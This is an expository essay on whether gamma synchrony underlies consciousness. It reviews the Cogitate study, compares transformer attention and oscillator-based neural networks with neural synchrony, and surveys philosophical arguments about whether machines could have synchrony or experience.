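The largest recent experiment on synchrony and consciousness, by the Cogitate Consortium, was designed to test two rival theories, neither of them Prinz's. One was Dehaene's global neuronal workspace theory. The other, integrated information theory, identifies consciousness with a network's ability to influence itself as a unified whole. Proponents of both theories agreed on predictions in advance, and neutral researchers collected and analyzed the data. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports results from 256 people.

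Participants saw faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. Integrated information theory predicted gamma synchrony between early visual areas (V1 and V2) and the areas that respond to faces or objects, lasting as long as the experience. The workspace theory predicted brief gamma or beta synchrony between those face and object areas and the prefrontal cortex, about 0.3 to 0.5 seconds after the picture appeared.

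The planned analysis measured how constant the phase difference between areas was, and it supported neither prediction. Recordings from electrodes inside the skull showed brief synchrony between early visual areas and the face and object areas, but only at 2 to 25 hertz. Most of this synchrony came from both areas responding when the picture appeared. MEG recordings also showed synchrony only at low frequencies.

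An exploratory analysis instead compared the strength of activity in pairs of areas. The strength of gamma in the prefrontal cortex rose and fell with that in the face and object areas, at the time the workspace theory had predicted. But two gamma rhythms can grow stronger together even as the timing between their cycles varies, so this is not evidence of the phase relation that communication through coherence requires.

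For Prinz, the study bears mainly on whether gamma synchrony is necessary for conscious experience. People clearly saw the pictures, but the phase measure detected no gamma synchrony between the areas that responded to them. A vectorwave that carries an experience should also presumably last as long as the experience, yet only 8 of 53 face-selective electrodes stayed active for as long as the face was on the screen. However, Ferrante and colleagues measured this activity at 70 to 150 hertz, as a sign of firing, so a slower gamma rhythm might have continued unnoticed.

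The study is a limited test of Prinz's theory. The analysis looked for synchrony that was stronger for one category of picture than for another, so any synchrony common to everything people saw would have canceled out. Only 12 of the electrodes inside the skull were in V1 or V2, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. The evidence against gamma synchrony in those early areas ranged from almost none to moderate, with the data between 1.15 and 4.9 times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one. Phase is also hard to estimate from signals that combine the activity of many cells. And Prinz never predicted synchrony between V1 and the face areas in particular.

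The study provides even less evidence about whether gamma is sufficient for awareness or marks it, since all the pictures were visible. Without an unseen picture for comparison, nobody could tell whether any gamma in the recordings went with experience or just with processing an image. Ferrante and colleagues note that a synchrony theory of consciousness does not share integrated information theory's prediction about connections between areas.

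Proponents of the workspace theory have since published their own interpretation of the data, according to *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, an article from October 2026. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, by Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (February 2026), sets out plans to test the same theories in monkeys and mice. Animal experiments can record from individual neurons, which the human study could not. If such experiments include stimuli that the animals fail to perceive, they could show whether the cells that represent a stimulus fire in synchrony only when the animal perceives it.

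## Do artificial networks contain anything like synchrony?

Most artificial networks have nothing like gamma synchrony, because their units have no rhythms to align. This includes transformers, the networks behind current large language models, even though their central operation is called attention. Some researchers have built networks whose units have phases or rhythms. In several of these, alignment between units seems to improve performance, but ordinary arithmetic usually still determines which information gets through.

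### How a transformer selects information

A transformer divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each one as a vector. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, gives this formula for attention:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

The network computes a query, a key and a value vector for every token. Roughly, the query describes the information that would be useful for updating the token, the key describes the information the token offers to others, and the value is that information. Q, K and V are tables of all the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of a key. The product QKᵀ scores every query against every key, and softmax then turns each query's scores into positive weights that add up to 1.

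Suppose the network is updating the last token in "Apples taste sweet", and the query for "sweet" is (1, 1, 1, 1).

| Token | Key | Query × key | Divided by √4 | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apples | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 0.67 | (10, 0) |
| taste | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.24 | (0, 10) |
| sweet | (1, −1, 1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | (10, 10) |

To get the weights, the network raises e to the power of each score, which gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and divides each result by the total. It then multiplies each value by its weight and adds the results, which gives (7.6, 3.3), mostly from "Apples".

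This calculation does not depend on when signals arrive. A computer could work out the three scores in any order, or pause for an hour between them, and get the same answer. In the earlier example of the apple and the pear, by contrast, a delay of 12.5 milliseconds was enough to exclude the pear.

Many transformers keep track of word order by rotating each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position, so the attention score between two tokens reflects how far apart they are. Nunley (2026), in *Kuramoto Attention*, interprets such a rotation as a phase that drifts with position. But this is not synchrony, because the rotation is the same whatever the tokens mean, and one token's angle never moves toward another's.

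### Comparing attention with gamma

Transformer attention can still do some of the jobs that neuroscientists have proposed for gamma.

| Job | Gamma synchrony | Transformer attention |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthening a signal | Spikes arrive together and have more effect | A large weight multiplies the value |
| Routing | Spikes have more effect when the receiver is excitable | A token's query determines which other tokens contribute |
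| Binding | Cells for the same object fire together | Features of the same object can end up in one vector |

The resemblance is closest for routing, which is what Prinz's account of attention needs. "Sweet" drew mainly on "Apples", but a token with a different query could have drawn mainly on "taste". Tokens also compete, because the weights add up to 1 and one token can gain weight only if others lose it. Communication through coherence produces competition differently, when the attended group's volley triggers inhibition that blocks its rival.

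Transformers are less similar to this theory in how they bind features. If synchrony binds features, the cells for red and the cells for a square can stay separate, and firing together marks the two features as parts of one object. A transformer has no such timing mark, but it can bind the color to the shape by copying information about the color into the vector that represents the shape.

The processor that runs a transformer does have a rhythm, set by a clock that ticks a billion or more times a second and triggers each step of its circuits. But the clock times every operation the same way, whether it involves "Apples" with its weight of 0.67 or "sweet" with its weight of 0.09. Gamma could select a signal only because attended and ignored signals arrive at different points in the receiver's cycle. Slowing the clock would delay the transformer's answer without changing any of the weights.

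### Units with a phase

An ordinary unit in an artificial network produces a single number. *Binding threshold units with artificial oscillatory neurons* (2025) explains that this number stands for a neuron's activity averaged over time, such as its firing rate. The average omits when the neuron fired, so it can't show whether two neurons fired together.

In *Neuronal Synchrony in Complex-Valued Deep Networks* (2013), David Reichert and Thomas Serre gave each unit a complex number, which can be drawn as an arrow. The arrow's length represents the unit's firing rate, and its angle represents the phase. If a unit adds two inputs of length 1, the total is 2 when they have the same phase, about 1.4 when they are 90 degrees apart, and 0 when they are opposite. Inputs with the same phase therefore have more effect, as spikes that arrive together do in the brain. Reichert and Serre had some success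 adding phases to networks already trained without them.

In *Complex-Valued Autoencoders for Object Discovery* (2022), Sindy Löwe and colleagues used the same kind of number to separate the objects in a picture. Their network learns to compress and reconstruct images without anyone labeling the objects. The length of each number represents whether a feature is present, and its phase represents which other features that feature belongs with. After training, pixels of the same object tend to have similar phases.

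*Recurrent Complex-Weighted Autoencoders for Unsupervised Object Discovery* (2024), by Anand Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, describes a later network that starts with random phases and processes the image several times. The phases hold the network's current estimate of which features belong together, and each pass can improve that estimate.

These networks are based on the idea of binding by synchrony, but they use phases as labels. In the 2022 network, two pixels can share a phase of 40 degrees without anything oscillating, just as two files can have the same color tag. The labels group all the objects in a scene without favoring any of them, so they perform binding but not attention.

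### Oscillators that pull on one another

In 1975, the physicist Yoshiki Kuramoto introduced an equation for oscillators that influence each other's timing:

dθᵢ/dt = ωᵢ + Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ sin(θⱼ − θᵢ)

Here θᵢ is the phase of oscillator i, ωᵢ is the speed at which it would run on its own, and Jᵢⱼ is how strongly oscillator j acts on it. A positive J pulls the phases together, and a negative J pushes them apart.

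Suppose two oscillators have phases of 0 and 90 degrees. Both have a natural speed of 1 radian (about 57 degrees) per second, and J is 1 in both directions. In a step of 0.1 seconds, each would advance 5.7 degrees on its own. The coupling moves the oscillator at 0 forward by another 5.7 degrees and holds the other back by the same amount. Their new phases are 11.5 and 90 degrees, so the gap has shrunk to 78.5 degrees. After another step it is about 67 degrees, and eventually the two oscillators synchronize.

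Subtracting one oscillator's equation from the other's gives the earlier model of two gamma rhythms in V1, apart from the units. *Binding threshold units with artificial oscillatory neurons* also notes that, under certain conditions, the Kuramoto equation describes real neurons that fire regularly and influence one another through pulses. The equation is therefore a reasonable simplification of neural synchrony.

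*Artificial Kuramoto Oscillatory Neurons* (Miyato, Löwe and colleagues, 2024) describes a network, AKOrN, built from units of this kind. Each unit is an arrow of length 1, usually in four dimensions, so only its direction carries information. The input pulls on the arrows, and the arrows pull on one another for a set number of steps. Another part of the network then reads the resulting pattern and passes it on.

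The table shows Miyato and colleagues' results for how well several networks separated objects in three sets of computer-generated images. A score of 0 is chance level, and 100 means the groups match the objects perfectly.

| Network | Tetrominoes (block shapes) | dSprites (flat shapes) | CLEVR (solid objects) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex-valued autoencoder (2022) | 78 | 51 | 27 |
| Recurrent complex-weighted autoencoder (2024) | 89 | 82 | 59 |
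| AKOrN with self-attention | 88.6 | 78.3 | 91.0 |
| Slot attention, which has no phases | 99.5 | 91.3 | 98.8 |

Slot attention gives each object a separate place in memory, and it beat all the networks with phases. This is strong evidence that artificial networks don't need phases to bind features. But synchrony can still be useful. Results on photographs were mixed, based on scores that measure how well the groups overlap with the objects. AKOrN, which uses synchrony, scored 52.0 on PascalVOC, slightly above the best slot-based method's 50.4, but it scored 31.3 on COCO2017, below the best slot-based method's 35.0.

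AKOrN also solved every Sudoku test puzzle that had about as many given digits as its training puzzles. On harder puzzles with fewer digits, it solved 17 percent when run for as many steps as in training and 52 percent when run for more. Choosing the best of many attempts raised this to 89.5 percent. A similar network that repeated ordinary self-attention improved from 14 to 34 percent with extra steps.

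The four dimensions weaken the comparison with gamma. An arrow in two dimensions has a single angle and behaves much like one of Kuramoto's oscillators. When Miyato and colleagues used two dimensions, the score for separating objects in a harder set of images fell from 80.5 to 44.6, and the network solved almost no Sudoku puzzles. The two-dimensional network was still much better than ordinary networks trained on noisy images at resisting images altered to fool it. So units with something close to a real phase can be useful, but the results on objects and Sudoku depend on units that can align in more ways than a rhythm can.

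The arrows always have length 1, so they also can't show that a feature is absent, as a neuron can by not firing. Miyato and colleagues expect AKOrN to do poorly on tasks that require remembering whether something happened. This matters for comparisons with Prinz's theory because, in that theory, synchrony makes information available to working memory.

### Networks whose activity unfolds over time

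Sakana AI's Continuous Thought Machine uses the activity of its units over time as its main representation (Darlow, Regan and colleagues, *Continuous Thought Machines*, 2025). It processes an image in a series of steps called ticks. Each unit has its own small network, which calculates the unit's next output from its recent inputs.

The machine multiplies two units' outputs at each tick and adds up the products, and Darlow and colleagues call the total synchronization. If two units both produce 1, −1, 1, −1 over four ticks, the total is 4, but if one of them produces −1, 1, −1, 1 instead, it is −4. Two units that each produce a steady 1 also total 4, although neither has a rhythm. Tripling both units' outputs would raise the total to 36 without changing their timing.

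This measure is therefore much broader than the phase-locking value. *Continuous Memory Machines* (2026) describes it as a set of correlations over time, but even a correlation would subtract each unit's average and so show no relation between the two steady units. *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve* (2026), an analysis of the machine's image classifier, describes the measure as acting like a memory, which seems right, since the measure adds up what has happened so far.

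The machine turns some of these scores into a query, then uses ordinary transformer attention to select part of the image. Synchronization thus influences the query, and a softmax makes the selection. *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve* also found that much of the schedule by which attention moves is the same for different images, so an image's content can't be the only thing that determines which parts are selected.

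The machine classified 72.5 percent of images correctly on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories, well below the best networks. It did better on tasks that require many steps. In one, it received a few handwritten digits and then instructions for adding or subtracting some of them. Darlow and colleagues report that, with ten ticks per input, the machine was more than 96 percent accurate on the hardest problems of the kind used in training, while an LSTM, an older kind of network with memory, scored 21 percent or less. By the time the machine had to answer, the digits were too far back for its units to process directly, so it must have kept information about them in its later activity. With only one tick per input, the LSTM learned better at first.

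Other networks oscillate by design. In *The functional role of oscillatory dynamics in neocortical circuits* (2025), Felix Effenberger, Wolf Singer and colleagues made each unit a damped oscillator, like a weight on a spring. Input starts the unit oscillating, the oscillation fades unless more input arrives, and connected units disturb one another's rhythms. On standard pattern recognition tasks, these networks learned faster and tolerated more noise than networks without oscillations. Miyato and colleagues add that giving the units different natural frequencies helped control synchrony and increased the network's capacity. *An analog-electronic implementation of a harmonic oscillator recurrent neural network* (2025) applies the same design to electronic circuits.

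Timing can also be physical in spiking networks, whose units collect input until they reach a threshold and then send a brief pulse. An ordinary computer can calculate the spikes of such a network, but neuromorphic chips have circuits built to produce them. In BrainScaleS, an analog system developed at Heidelberg University, voltages in the circuits rise and fall continuously, about a thousand times faster than in neurons. A 40-hertz rhythm in the brain would correspond to about 40,000 hertz on the chip. A pulse that arrived while the receiving circuit was inhibited would lose much of its effect, as a spike from the pear group did.

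But a spiking network doesn't have to use synchrony. It can represent information by the number of spikes alone, in which case shifting each spike by a small random amount would make little difference. If the same shift ruined the network's ability to favor one input, that would be good evidence that the network was using spike timing to select it.

### Attention through synchronization

*Attention by Synchronization in Coupled Oscillator Networks* (Pasqualetti and Guo, 2026) is the most direct attempt to put synchronization inside the transformer's attention operation. It replaces the softmax with oscillators so that attention could run on physical devices that use little energy.

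In their design, fixed oscillators called anchors attract free ones, and the network calculates the strength of each attraction from the input. If two anchors at 0 and 90 degrees attract a free oscillator with strengths of 3 and 1, it settles at about 18 degrees, closer to the stronger anchor. The network then calculates attention weights from how closely the free oscillator aligns with each anchor, which here gives about 0.60 and 0.40.

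This resembles selection by synchrony, since the weights depend on which anchor the oscillator aligns with. Accuracy at recognizing spoken words was 90.6 percent with oscillators and 90.0 percent with softmax when both had the same kind of information about where each short slice of sound came in the recording. On a grammar task with very small networks, 3 of 50 oscillator networks failed to train properly, compared with 12 of 50 softmax networks. Softmax was still better at predicting text.

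However, the free oscillators don't influence one another, and Pasqualetti and Guo set their natural frequencies to zero. The oscillators turn toward a resting position and stop, so there is no continuing rhythm. The software experiments don't simulate the turning, because a formula gives the final position directly. *Selective Synchronization Attention* (2026) also uses a formula for the result of synchronization, in place of ordinary attention.

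In Nunley's design, by contrast, each token has a set of phases. A softmax chooses which earlier tokens matter, and the token's phases then move toward the average phases of the chosen tokens. Nunley compared networks of two sizes with ordinary transformers, measuring the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of computer code, where lower is better. At 5 million parameters, the synchronizing network needed 1.127 bits and the transformer 1.137. At 1 million, the transformer did better, with 1.223 bits against 1.235.

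In Nunley's trained network, tokens were closely aligned in phase with the tokens they attended to, while the phases across all tokens became more varied in later layers. This resembles the monkey experiments, in which V4 synchronized mainly with the V1 site for the relevant stimulus. In the network, though, we know that the softmax selects the tokens and the alignment follows from that selection. Someone who saw only a recording of the phases might conclude that synchrony had selected them.

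The alignment can still affect the next layer, which uses the new phases to calculate its attention weights. Yates similarly suggested that in the brain, earlier communication could produce synchrony that helps later communication.

### What happens without synchrony

If synchrony does the selecting, removing it and keeping everything else the same should make a network perform much worse. The table lists the closest tests. Scores for the text tasks are in bits per character, so lower is better.

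| Network and task | What the researchers removed | Score with it | Score without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AKOrN, separating objects | Kuramoto update | 80.5 | 66.2 |
| AKOrN, ordinary Sudoku | Kuramoto update | 100% | 59.8% |
| Kuramoto Attention, predicting text | Averaging of phases | 1.64 | about 1.89 |
| Frustrated synchronization, predicting text | Fixed phase offsets | 1.605 | 1.603 |

The AKOrN results show that the update matters a great deal, but not exactly why. Miyato and colleagues removed two operations, one that keeps each change at a right angle to the arrow and one that keeps the arrow's length at 1. Removing only the right-angle operation lowered the score for objects only slightly, from 80.5 to 79.0, so most of the benefit seems to come from the fixed length. Fixing the length helps make the units behave like oscillators, but it may improve the score simply by keeping their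 activity from growing out of control. The Sudoku score without the update also varied enormously between runs, which suggests that some runs nearly solved the task while others failed completely.

Nunley's result is better evidence that synchronization itself helps, because the replacement was the kind of learned value an ordinary transformer uses. But it concerns what happens to information the softmax has already selected. AKOrN's self-attention version also uses a softmax to set how strongly units pull on one another. Both networks could still select information without synchrony, but they would combine it less usefully.

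*Attention as Frustrated Synchronization* (2026) tested whether fixed offsets in the coupling between phases help a network. The offsets helped slightly early in training but made no significant difference by the end. In the brain, the right lag between sender and receiver could determine whether a signal gets through. This network learned to do without fixed offsets, though it still had other ways to coordinate its phases.

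The comparisons between the Continuous Thought Machine and an LSTM don't isolate the effect of synchronization, because the LSTM also lacks the small networks inside each unit. Darlow and colleagues first tried using the units' activity at a single moment, but had trouble getting stable behavior because the units oscillated. Measuring activity over many ticks solved this practical problem, which suggests that the measure is useful but isn't evidence that timing selects anything. Effenberger and colleagues' comparison has a similar limit, since it removes the oscillations altogether and tests recognition rather than selection.

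Pasqualetti and Guo's design is the best candidate for synchrony that selects, because moving a free oscillator closer to another anchor would change the attention weights. When they tested it with a fixed, random version of the values, accuracy on the spoken words fell by only about half a percentage point. They acknowledge that this does not isolate the oscillators' contribution, since other parts of the network could still learn. The software already gets the same weights from a formula, so it does not need the oscillators to synchronize. Synchronizing would produce the weights only on a physical device, and even then a digital computer would first calculate how strongly each anchor attracts the oscillator, which largely determines where it settles.

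## Can a machine have synchrony, or only simulate it?

A machine can have synchrony if its parts physically oscillate and influence one another's timing. A program that simulates oscillators doesn't have it, although it can use their calculated phases to select information. Philosophers disagree about whether synchrony in an electronic circuit would be close enough to synchrony in a brain to matter for consciousness. Some regard synchrony as a pattern in time that many materials could have, while others think the brain's rhythms are one of the physical features that set brains apart from computers.

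### Synchrony as a pattern in time

Yates treats synchrony as a pattern, a view he reaches through a dilemma about how experiences can cause anything. If pain is identical to a type of neural activity, it can make someone cry out, but creatures with very different brains can't feel it. If many kinds of physical state can realize pain, those creatures can feel it, but the physical state, not the pain, seems to do all the causing. This follows from a widely held principle that a realized property inherits all its causal powers from its realizer. Yates argues that this principle is false of patterns.

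His example is the shape of a water molecule. Its two bonds between oxygen and hydrogen meet at about 104.5 degrees. The oxygen pulls the shared electrons toward itself, so each bond is slightly negative at the oxygen end and slightly positive at the hydrogen end. These polarities would cancel in a straight molecule, but because the water molecule is bent, they partly add up and give it a negative side and a positive side. This polarity is why water is liquid at room temperature and why a microwave oven can heat it.

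Three plastic balls in a laboratory model can form the same angle as the atoms in a water molecule, so many things can realize the shape. The model is not polar, because the angle produces polarity only in something with the right charges. Yates still thinks the angle contributes something of its own, since we cannot fully explain water's polarity without it. We can always replace an explanation in terms of function with one about whatever realizes the function, and we lose only generality. He thinks we would lose much more by leaving out the angle.

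Yates compares the frequencies of two groups of neurons to the distances between the atoms, and their phase difference to the angle between the bonds. The apple and pear groups sent equally strong signals, and their phase determined which one affected the receiver. Phase can have this effect only if the receiver is more sensitive at some phases than at others and the groups are connected.

It is doubtful, though, that the angle has powers of its own. Let B be the length of each bond and q the charge on each hydrogen atom, so the charge on the oxygen atom is −2q. The hydrogen atoms are 1.58B apart. We can calculate the strength of the polarity, p, from the charges and distances alone:

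p² = 4q²B² − q²(1.58B)² ≈ 1.5q²B²

This makes p about 1.2qB, the same result as adding the two bond dipoles at an angle of 104.5 degrees. Yates says we must deduce the angle before we can deduce the polarity, but this calculation never uses the angle. He could reply that the three distances already fix the angle, but then the angle looks like another way to describe the distances, with no additional powers. Similarly, someone who knew when every spike arrived and how excitable the receiver was at that moment could predict the spikes' effects without mentioning phase.

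This is a problem for Yates's solution to the dilemma, but less so for his view of machines. Plastic balls can be arranged at the same angle as the atoms in a water molecule, whether or not that angle has powers of its own, and electronic circuits can likewise have a phase relation.

### From causal work to experience

Yates then proposes that synchrony is part of what experience is. On this proposal, a system consciously represents an object when it represents the object through oscillations in electrical potential and its perceptual systems are synchronized with enough higher systems that represent the same object. The higher systems might classify the object or plan what to do with it. The connections between the systems must also produce the synchrony.

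Prinz requires only that a perception be available to working memory, whereas Yates requires the signals to actually reach the higher systems. But Yates does not require neurons. A receiving neuron responds to changes in its own membrane potential, however the sender caused them. Yates thinks it would be odd if experience depended on details that neurons don't pass on to one another. He concludes that silicon networks could be conscious if they represented objects through oscillations in potential and had suitable connections to other oscillating networks.

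Yates's reason for leaving out neurons also counts against requiring electricity. Two devices could synchronize by flashing lights at each other, with each responding only to the flashes. He gives no separate reason to exclude such devices.

A more serious difficulty is that a process can help cause experience without being part of it. A person whose heart stops loses consciousness within seconds, but the heartbeat is not part of the experience of seeing red. Synchrony might similarly deliver signals to parts of the brain where some other process makes them conscious. Yates acknowledges that a correlation between synchrony and consciousness does not show that synchrony is part of consciousness. The workspace theory, for example, can explain the correlation by treating synchrony as the brain's way of making information widely available.

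He describes his proposal as a sketch that is probably too simple, and he mainly aims to show that the dilemma has a solution. That is a good reason to explore the proposal, but not evidence that it is true. The proposal also assumes that synchrony helps neurons communicate, which researchers still dispute.

The proposal may also make consciousness too easy to build. Yates presents it as an improvement on functionalism, which the philosopher Ned Block criticized for implying that a large crowd of people could be conscious if they exchanged the right signals. Yates can exclude the crowd because it does not represent anything through synchronized oscillations in potential. But he allows that just two oscillating populations might, through their synchrony, represent something consciously to some degree. A pair of simple light-detecting circuits might then have a little consciousness, which many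 people would find as hard to accept as a conscious crowd.

### A stricter test for multiple realization

Even if a circuit can have synchrony, it may not count as a different realizer from the brain. The philosophers Polger and Shapiro, in *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016), argue that multiple realization is much rarer than most people suppose. They say that things of types A and B are multiple realizers of a kind if they meet four conditions:

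1. One way of classifying things puts A and B in the same kind.
2. Another way puts them in different kinds.
3. The features that make them different in the second classification are among those that make them alike in the first.
4. The difference between them is more than the usual variation among members of the kind they share.

They illustrate the test with the folding corkscrews that waiters carry. Two corkscrews with different-colored handles fail condition 3, because color has nothing to do with pulling corks. Handle length does matter, but a slight difference in length is ordinary variation, so it fails condition 4.

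The test is strict enough to exclude the rewired ferrets that apparently saw with their auditory cortex. According to Godman's review, *Polger and Shapiro's The Multiple Realization Book*, Polger and Shapiro think the rewired auditory cortex does not process vision in a relevantly different way from normal visual cortex.

Suppose an engineer builds a circuit in which one component raises a voltage and another lowers it after a delay, as excitatory and inhibitory neurons do in the gamma cycle. It uses transistors instead of ion channels, but its rhythm arises in the same way as the brain's. The difference in material is like that between a steel corkscrew and an aluminum one, which is not enough to pass the test. A phase-locked loop would be more likely to pass. This common electronic circuit measures the phase difference between two signals and speeds up or slows down an oscillator to keep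 it in step.

So the circuit most like the brain is the least likely to count as a different realizer. It could still be conscious. The circuit and the brain might belong to the same physical kind, and someone could then identify consciousness with that kind and include the circuit. Prinz would need a reason to limit the kind to neurons. Yates is content with either result, and says that if a silicon network is not a true case of multiple realization, it is "something near enough."

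### Rhythms as a feature of the hardware

In *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2023) thinks that a conscious machine would need to be physically more like a brain. He distinguishes two kinds of brain activity. In one, cells affect one another across synapses, forming a network. The other consists of large-scale electrical patterns, such as the rhythms that EEG records. These patterns come partly from charged particles moving across cell membranes without triggering a spike. He conjectures that experience depends on the combination of the two.

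*Biology, Brain Rhythms, and Consciousness* (Godfrey-Smith, 2026) argues that computers can easily have a physical version of the network but not of the rhythms. A program can run calculations that represent a rhythm, but that does not make the rhythm part of the machine. To have one, the machine would need a new kind of hardware, in which the sizes and shapes of the parts affected the rhythms and the units had something like cell membranes. Godfrey-Smith thinks someone might build such a machine, and that it would not have to be fully alive. The editors' introduction to the published version, *Studies on animal minds suggest consciousness is not computation*, goes further and suggests that perhaps only living brains can be conscious.

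Part of his case is that rhythms change with sleep, anesthesia and attention in many animals, including flies. He also argues from what experience is like. While you read, the page may be at the center of your attention, but your mood and energy level, sounds in the room and the feeling of your body also contribute to the experience. A large-scale electrical pattern that many influences alter at once seems to have a similar structure.

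The resemblance is suggestive, but it does not favor electrical rhythms in particular, because a program can also have an overall state that many inputs change at once. In a transformer, for example, the vector for a word changes with every word the network attends to.

Godfrey-Smith acknowledges that many neuroscientists think the rhythms are a by-product, no more important than the hum of an old computer. He points to experiments in which electrical stimulation through the scalp made a slow brain rhythm more synchronized and improved people's memory. These experiments are evidence that rhythms can do something useful, but they tested memory, not experience. Block objected that electric lights constantly expose people to flicker that might disturb brain rhythms, so if the rhythms matter so much, the flicker should have obvious effects on experience. In his 2023 talk, Godfrey-Smith called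 this a good question and offered no answer.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, distinguishes two claims that people who think biology matters might be making. One is that ordinary computers will never match some important ability of conscious animals. The other is that computers could match every such ability and still have no experience, because they lack some low-level process. He interprets Godfrey-Smith as making the first claim.

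But in the 2026 essay, Godfrey-Smith suggests that having a nervous system might make a rather fine-grained difference to thinking and a big difference to experience. That is closer to the claim about low-level processes, and Schwitzgebel thinks the burden of proof is on anyone who makes it. Godfrey-Smith would then have to explain why experience depends so heavily on something that has so little effect on an animal's abilities.

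### Are brain rhythms already computation?

Ruffini, in *Consciousness Is Not Computation*, replies to Godfrey-Smith that brain rhythms are themselves computation. He defines computation as a relation between two systems that change over time. System A computes system B if a simplified description of A and a simplified description of B follow exactly the same dynamics:

C(A) ≅ C(B)

For example, a computer that simulates the ocean computes the ocean, because numbers in its memory change in the same pattern as the water's temperature and currents. The relation works in both directions, so the ocean also computes the computer. On this definition, an oscillating brain computes as much as any chip.

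This is a good reply to the claim in the title of Godfrey-Smith's published essay, but it does not answer his argument about hardware. He could accept that brain rhythms are computation in Ruffini's sense and still hold that a program that models them doesn't have them, just as a simulated ocean contains no water.

As Ruffini states it, the definition also excludes very little. If we describe every state of a brain as "existing" and do the same for a rock, neither description ever changes, so by this definition the rock computes the brain. Ruffini needs to specify which descriptions count, and the disagreement about machines is largely about how much detail such a description should include.

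He himself suggests that experience might belong to systems that model the world, prefer some states to others, and plan by simulating the effects of their actions. None of these abilities requires a rhythm, but he grants that a system's physical material limits which computations it can perform, how fast they run, and how they connect with the surroundings. A brain simulation that ran a thousand times too slowly could reproduce every step of the brain's activity and still fail to catch a falling apple.

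Alexander Lerchner takes nearly the opposite position in *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026), published by Google DeepMind. He argues that symbolic computation is a description, not a physical process in its own right, and that it depends on someone who experiences the world and decides which physical states stand for which symbols. He concludes that AI can simulate experience but not instantiate it. He does not limit consciousness to living things, but he thinks any conscious artificial system would be conscious because of its physical constitution.

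Someone has to decide that the number 72 in a computer's memory stands for a phase of 72 degrees, but the voltages that store the number affect what the machine does next whether or not anyone interprets them. Lerchner's argument is therefore stronger against the claim that the machine has a rhythm than against the claim that it selects information.

These claims have to be judged separately because a simulation reproduces some things and not others. Calculating a 40-hertz rhythm does not make anything oscillate at 40 hertz, just as simulating a storm does not make anything wet. Selection is more like arithmetic, since a simulated pocket calculator gives real answers. If a program uses simulated phases to decide which of two messages to pass on, it really does pass on one and block the other.

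### Chips that suppress deviations

In *The case for neurons* (2024), the philosopher Johannes Kleiner and the physicist Tim Ludwig give a different reason to think that hardware matters. They argue that AI systems on present-day chips cannot be conscious if consciousness is "dynamically relevant." Something is dynamically relevant to a theory if taking it into account changes the theory's predictions of what happens over time. A heavy box in the trunk is dynamically relevant to a simple theory of how a car moves, but the color of the seats is not.

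Their argument has three premises:

1. Engineers design and test processors to prevent or suppress anything that would change the intended computation.
2. If consciousness is dynamically relevant and an AI system is conscious, its consciousness changes the computation.
3. AI systems run on such processors.

For example, electrons can leak through a thin insulating layer in a transistor, and engineers have to control this leakage to prevent errors. They would suppress an effect of consciousness in the same way, even if they didn't know its cause. So if consciousness must have such effects, the system cannot be conscious.

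Kleiner and Ludwig think it plausible that consciousness is dynamically relevant, because experiments on consciousness rely on what people report. If experience made no difference to the reports, we could learn nothing about it from the experiments. In an earlier version, *If consciousness is dynamically relevant, artificial intelligence isn't conscious* (2023), they called this a "very good, if not compelling" reason. They are more cautious in the 2024 paper, where they leave the assumption for further research.

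One of their examples suggests a reply. The temperature of a resistor affects how quickly a capacitor discharges through it, so temperature is dynamically relevant to a circuit theory that leaves it out. But a theory that described the motion of every atom in the resistor would already predict the discharge correctly, because the temperature depends on how the atoms move. Similarly, synchrony may have effects that a theory of firing rates would miss but a theory that described every spike and every membrane would include. If experience consists partly of synchrony, then experience can influence what people say without their neurons violating the laws of physics.

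Kleiner and Ludwig's proof does not cover this kind of influence. They assume that all the scientific theories they compare consciousness with agree with one another, down to a fundamental theory such as quantum theory. Consciousness is then dynamically relevant only if conscious systems depart from what the fundamental theory predicts. Someone who thinks that brains obey physics can reject dynamical relevance in this sense and still hold that experience makes a difference. Kleiner and Ludwig say that people who tie consciousness to a particular substrate can accept dynamical relevance or reject it.

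They are right, however, that engineers design digital chips so that small physical differences don't affect the result. Even if a gamma-like rhythm appeared in a processor's voltages, it could not make a transformer favor one word over another. In an analog circuit, where the size and timing of a voltage matter, a similar rhythm could change which signal gets through.

### Four devices

Suppose four devices each receive a signal for an apple and a signal for a pear, and send one of them to a memory store. A device selects by timing if changing when the two signals arrive, without changing their strength, can make it send the pear signal instead of the apple signal.

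The table applies only each view's condition about synchrony. Meeting that condition would not be enough for consciousness, because Yates also requires the right representations and higher systems, and Prinz also requires availability to working memory. On the strict reading of Prinz, the theory requires neurons that fire in the gamma range.

| Device | Is synchrony physically present? | What does the selecting? | Yates | Godfrey-Smith | Prinz, read strictly |
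|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analog circuit at 40 hertz | Yes | Timing | Met | Probably not met | Not met |
| The same circuit at 40 megahertz | Yes | Timing | Met | Probably not met | Not met |
| Slowed digital simulation | No | Calculated phases | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| Transformer | Only in the processor's clock | Calculated weights | Not met | Not met | Not met |

In the 40-hertz circuit, as in the earlier example of the brain, the apple signal arrives during the receiver's window and the pear signal arrives half a cycle later. On the strict reading of Prinz, the circuit has the right frequency but fails because it has no neurons. Godfrey-Smith would probably say that a few oscillators joined by wires have a rhythm but not the large-scale, diffuse activity of a brain. An engineer could come closer to meeting his requirement by letting the oscillators share an electric field, so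 that activity in one place slightly changes the voltages everywhere else.

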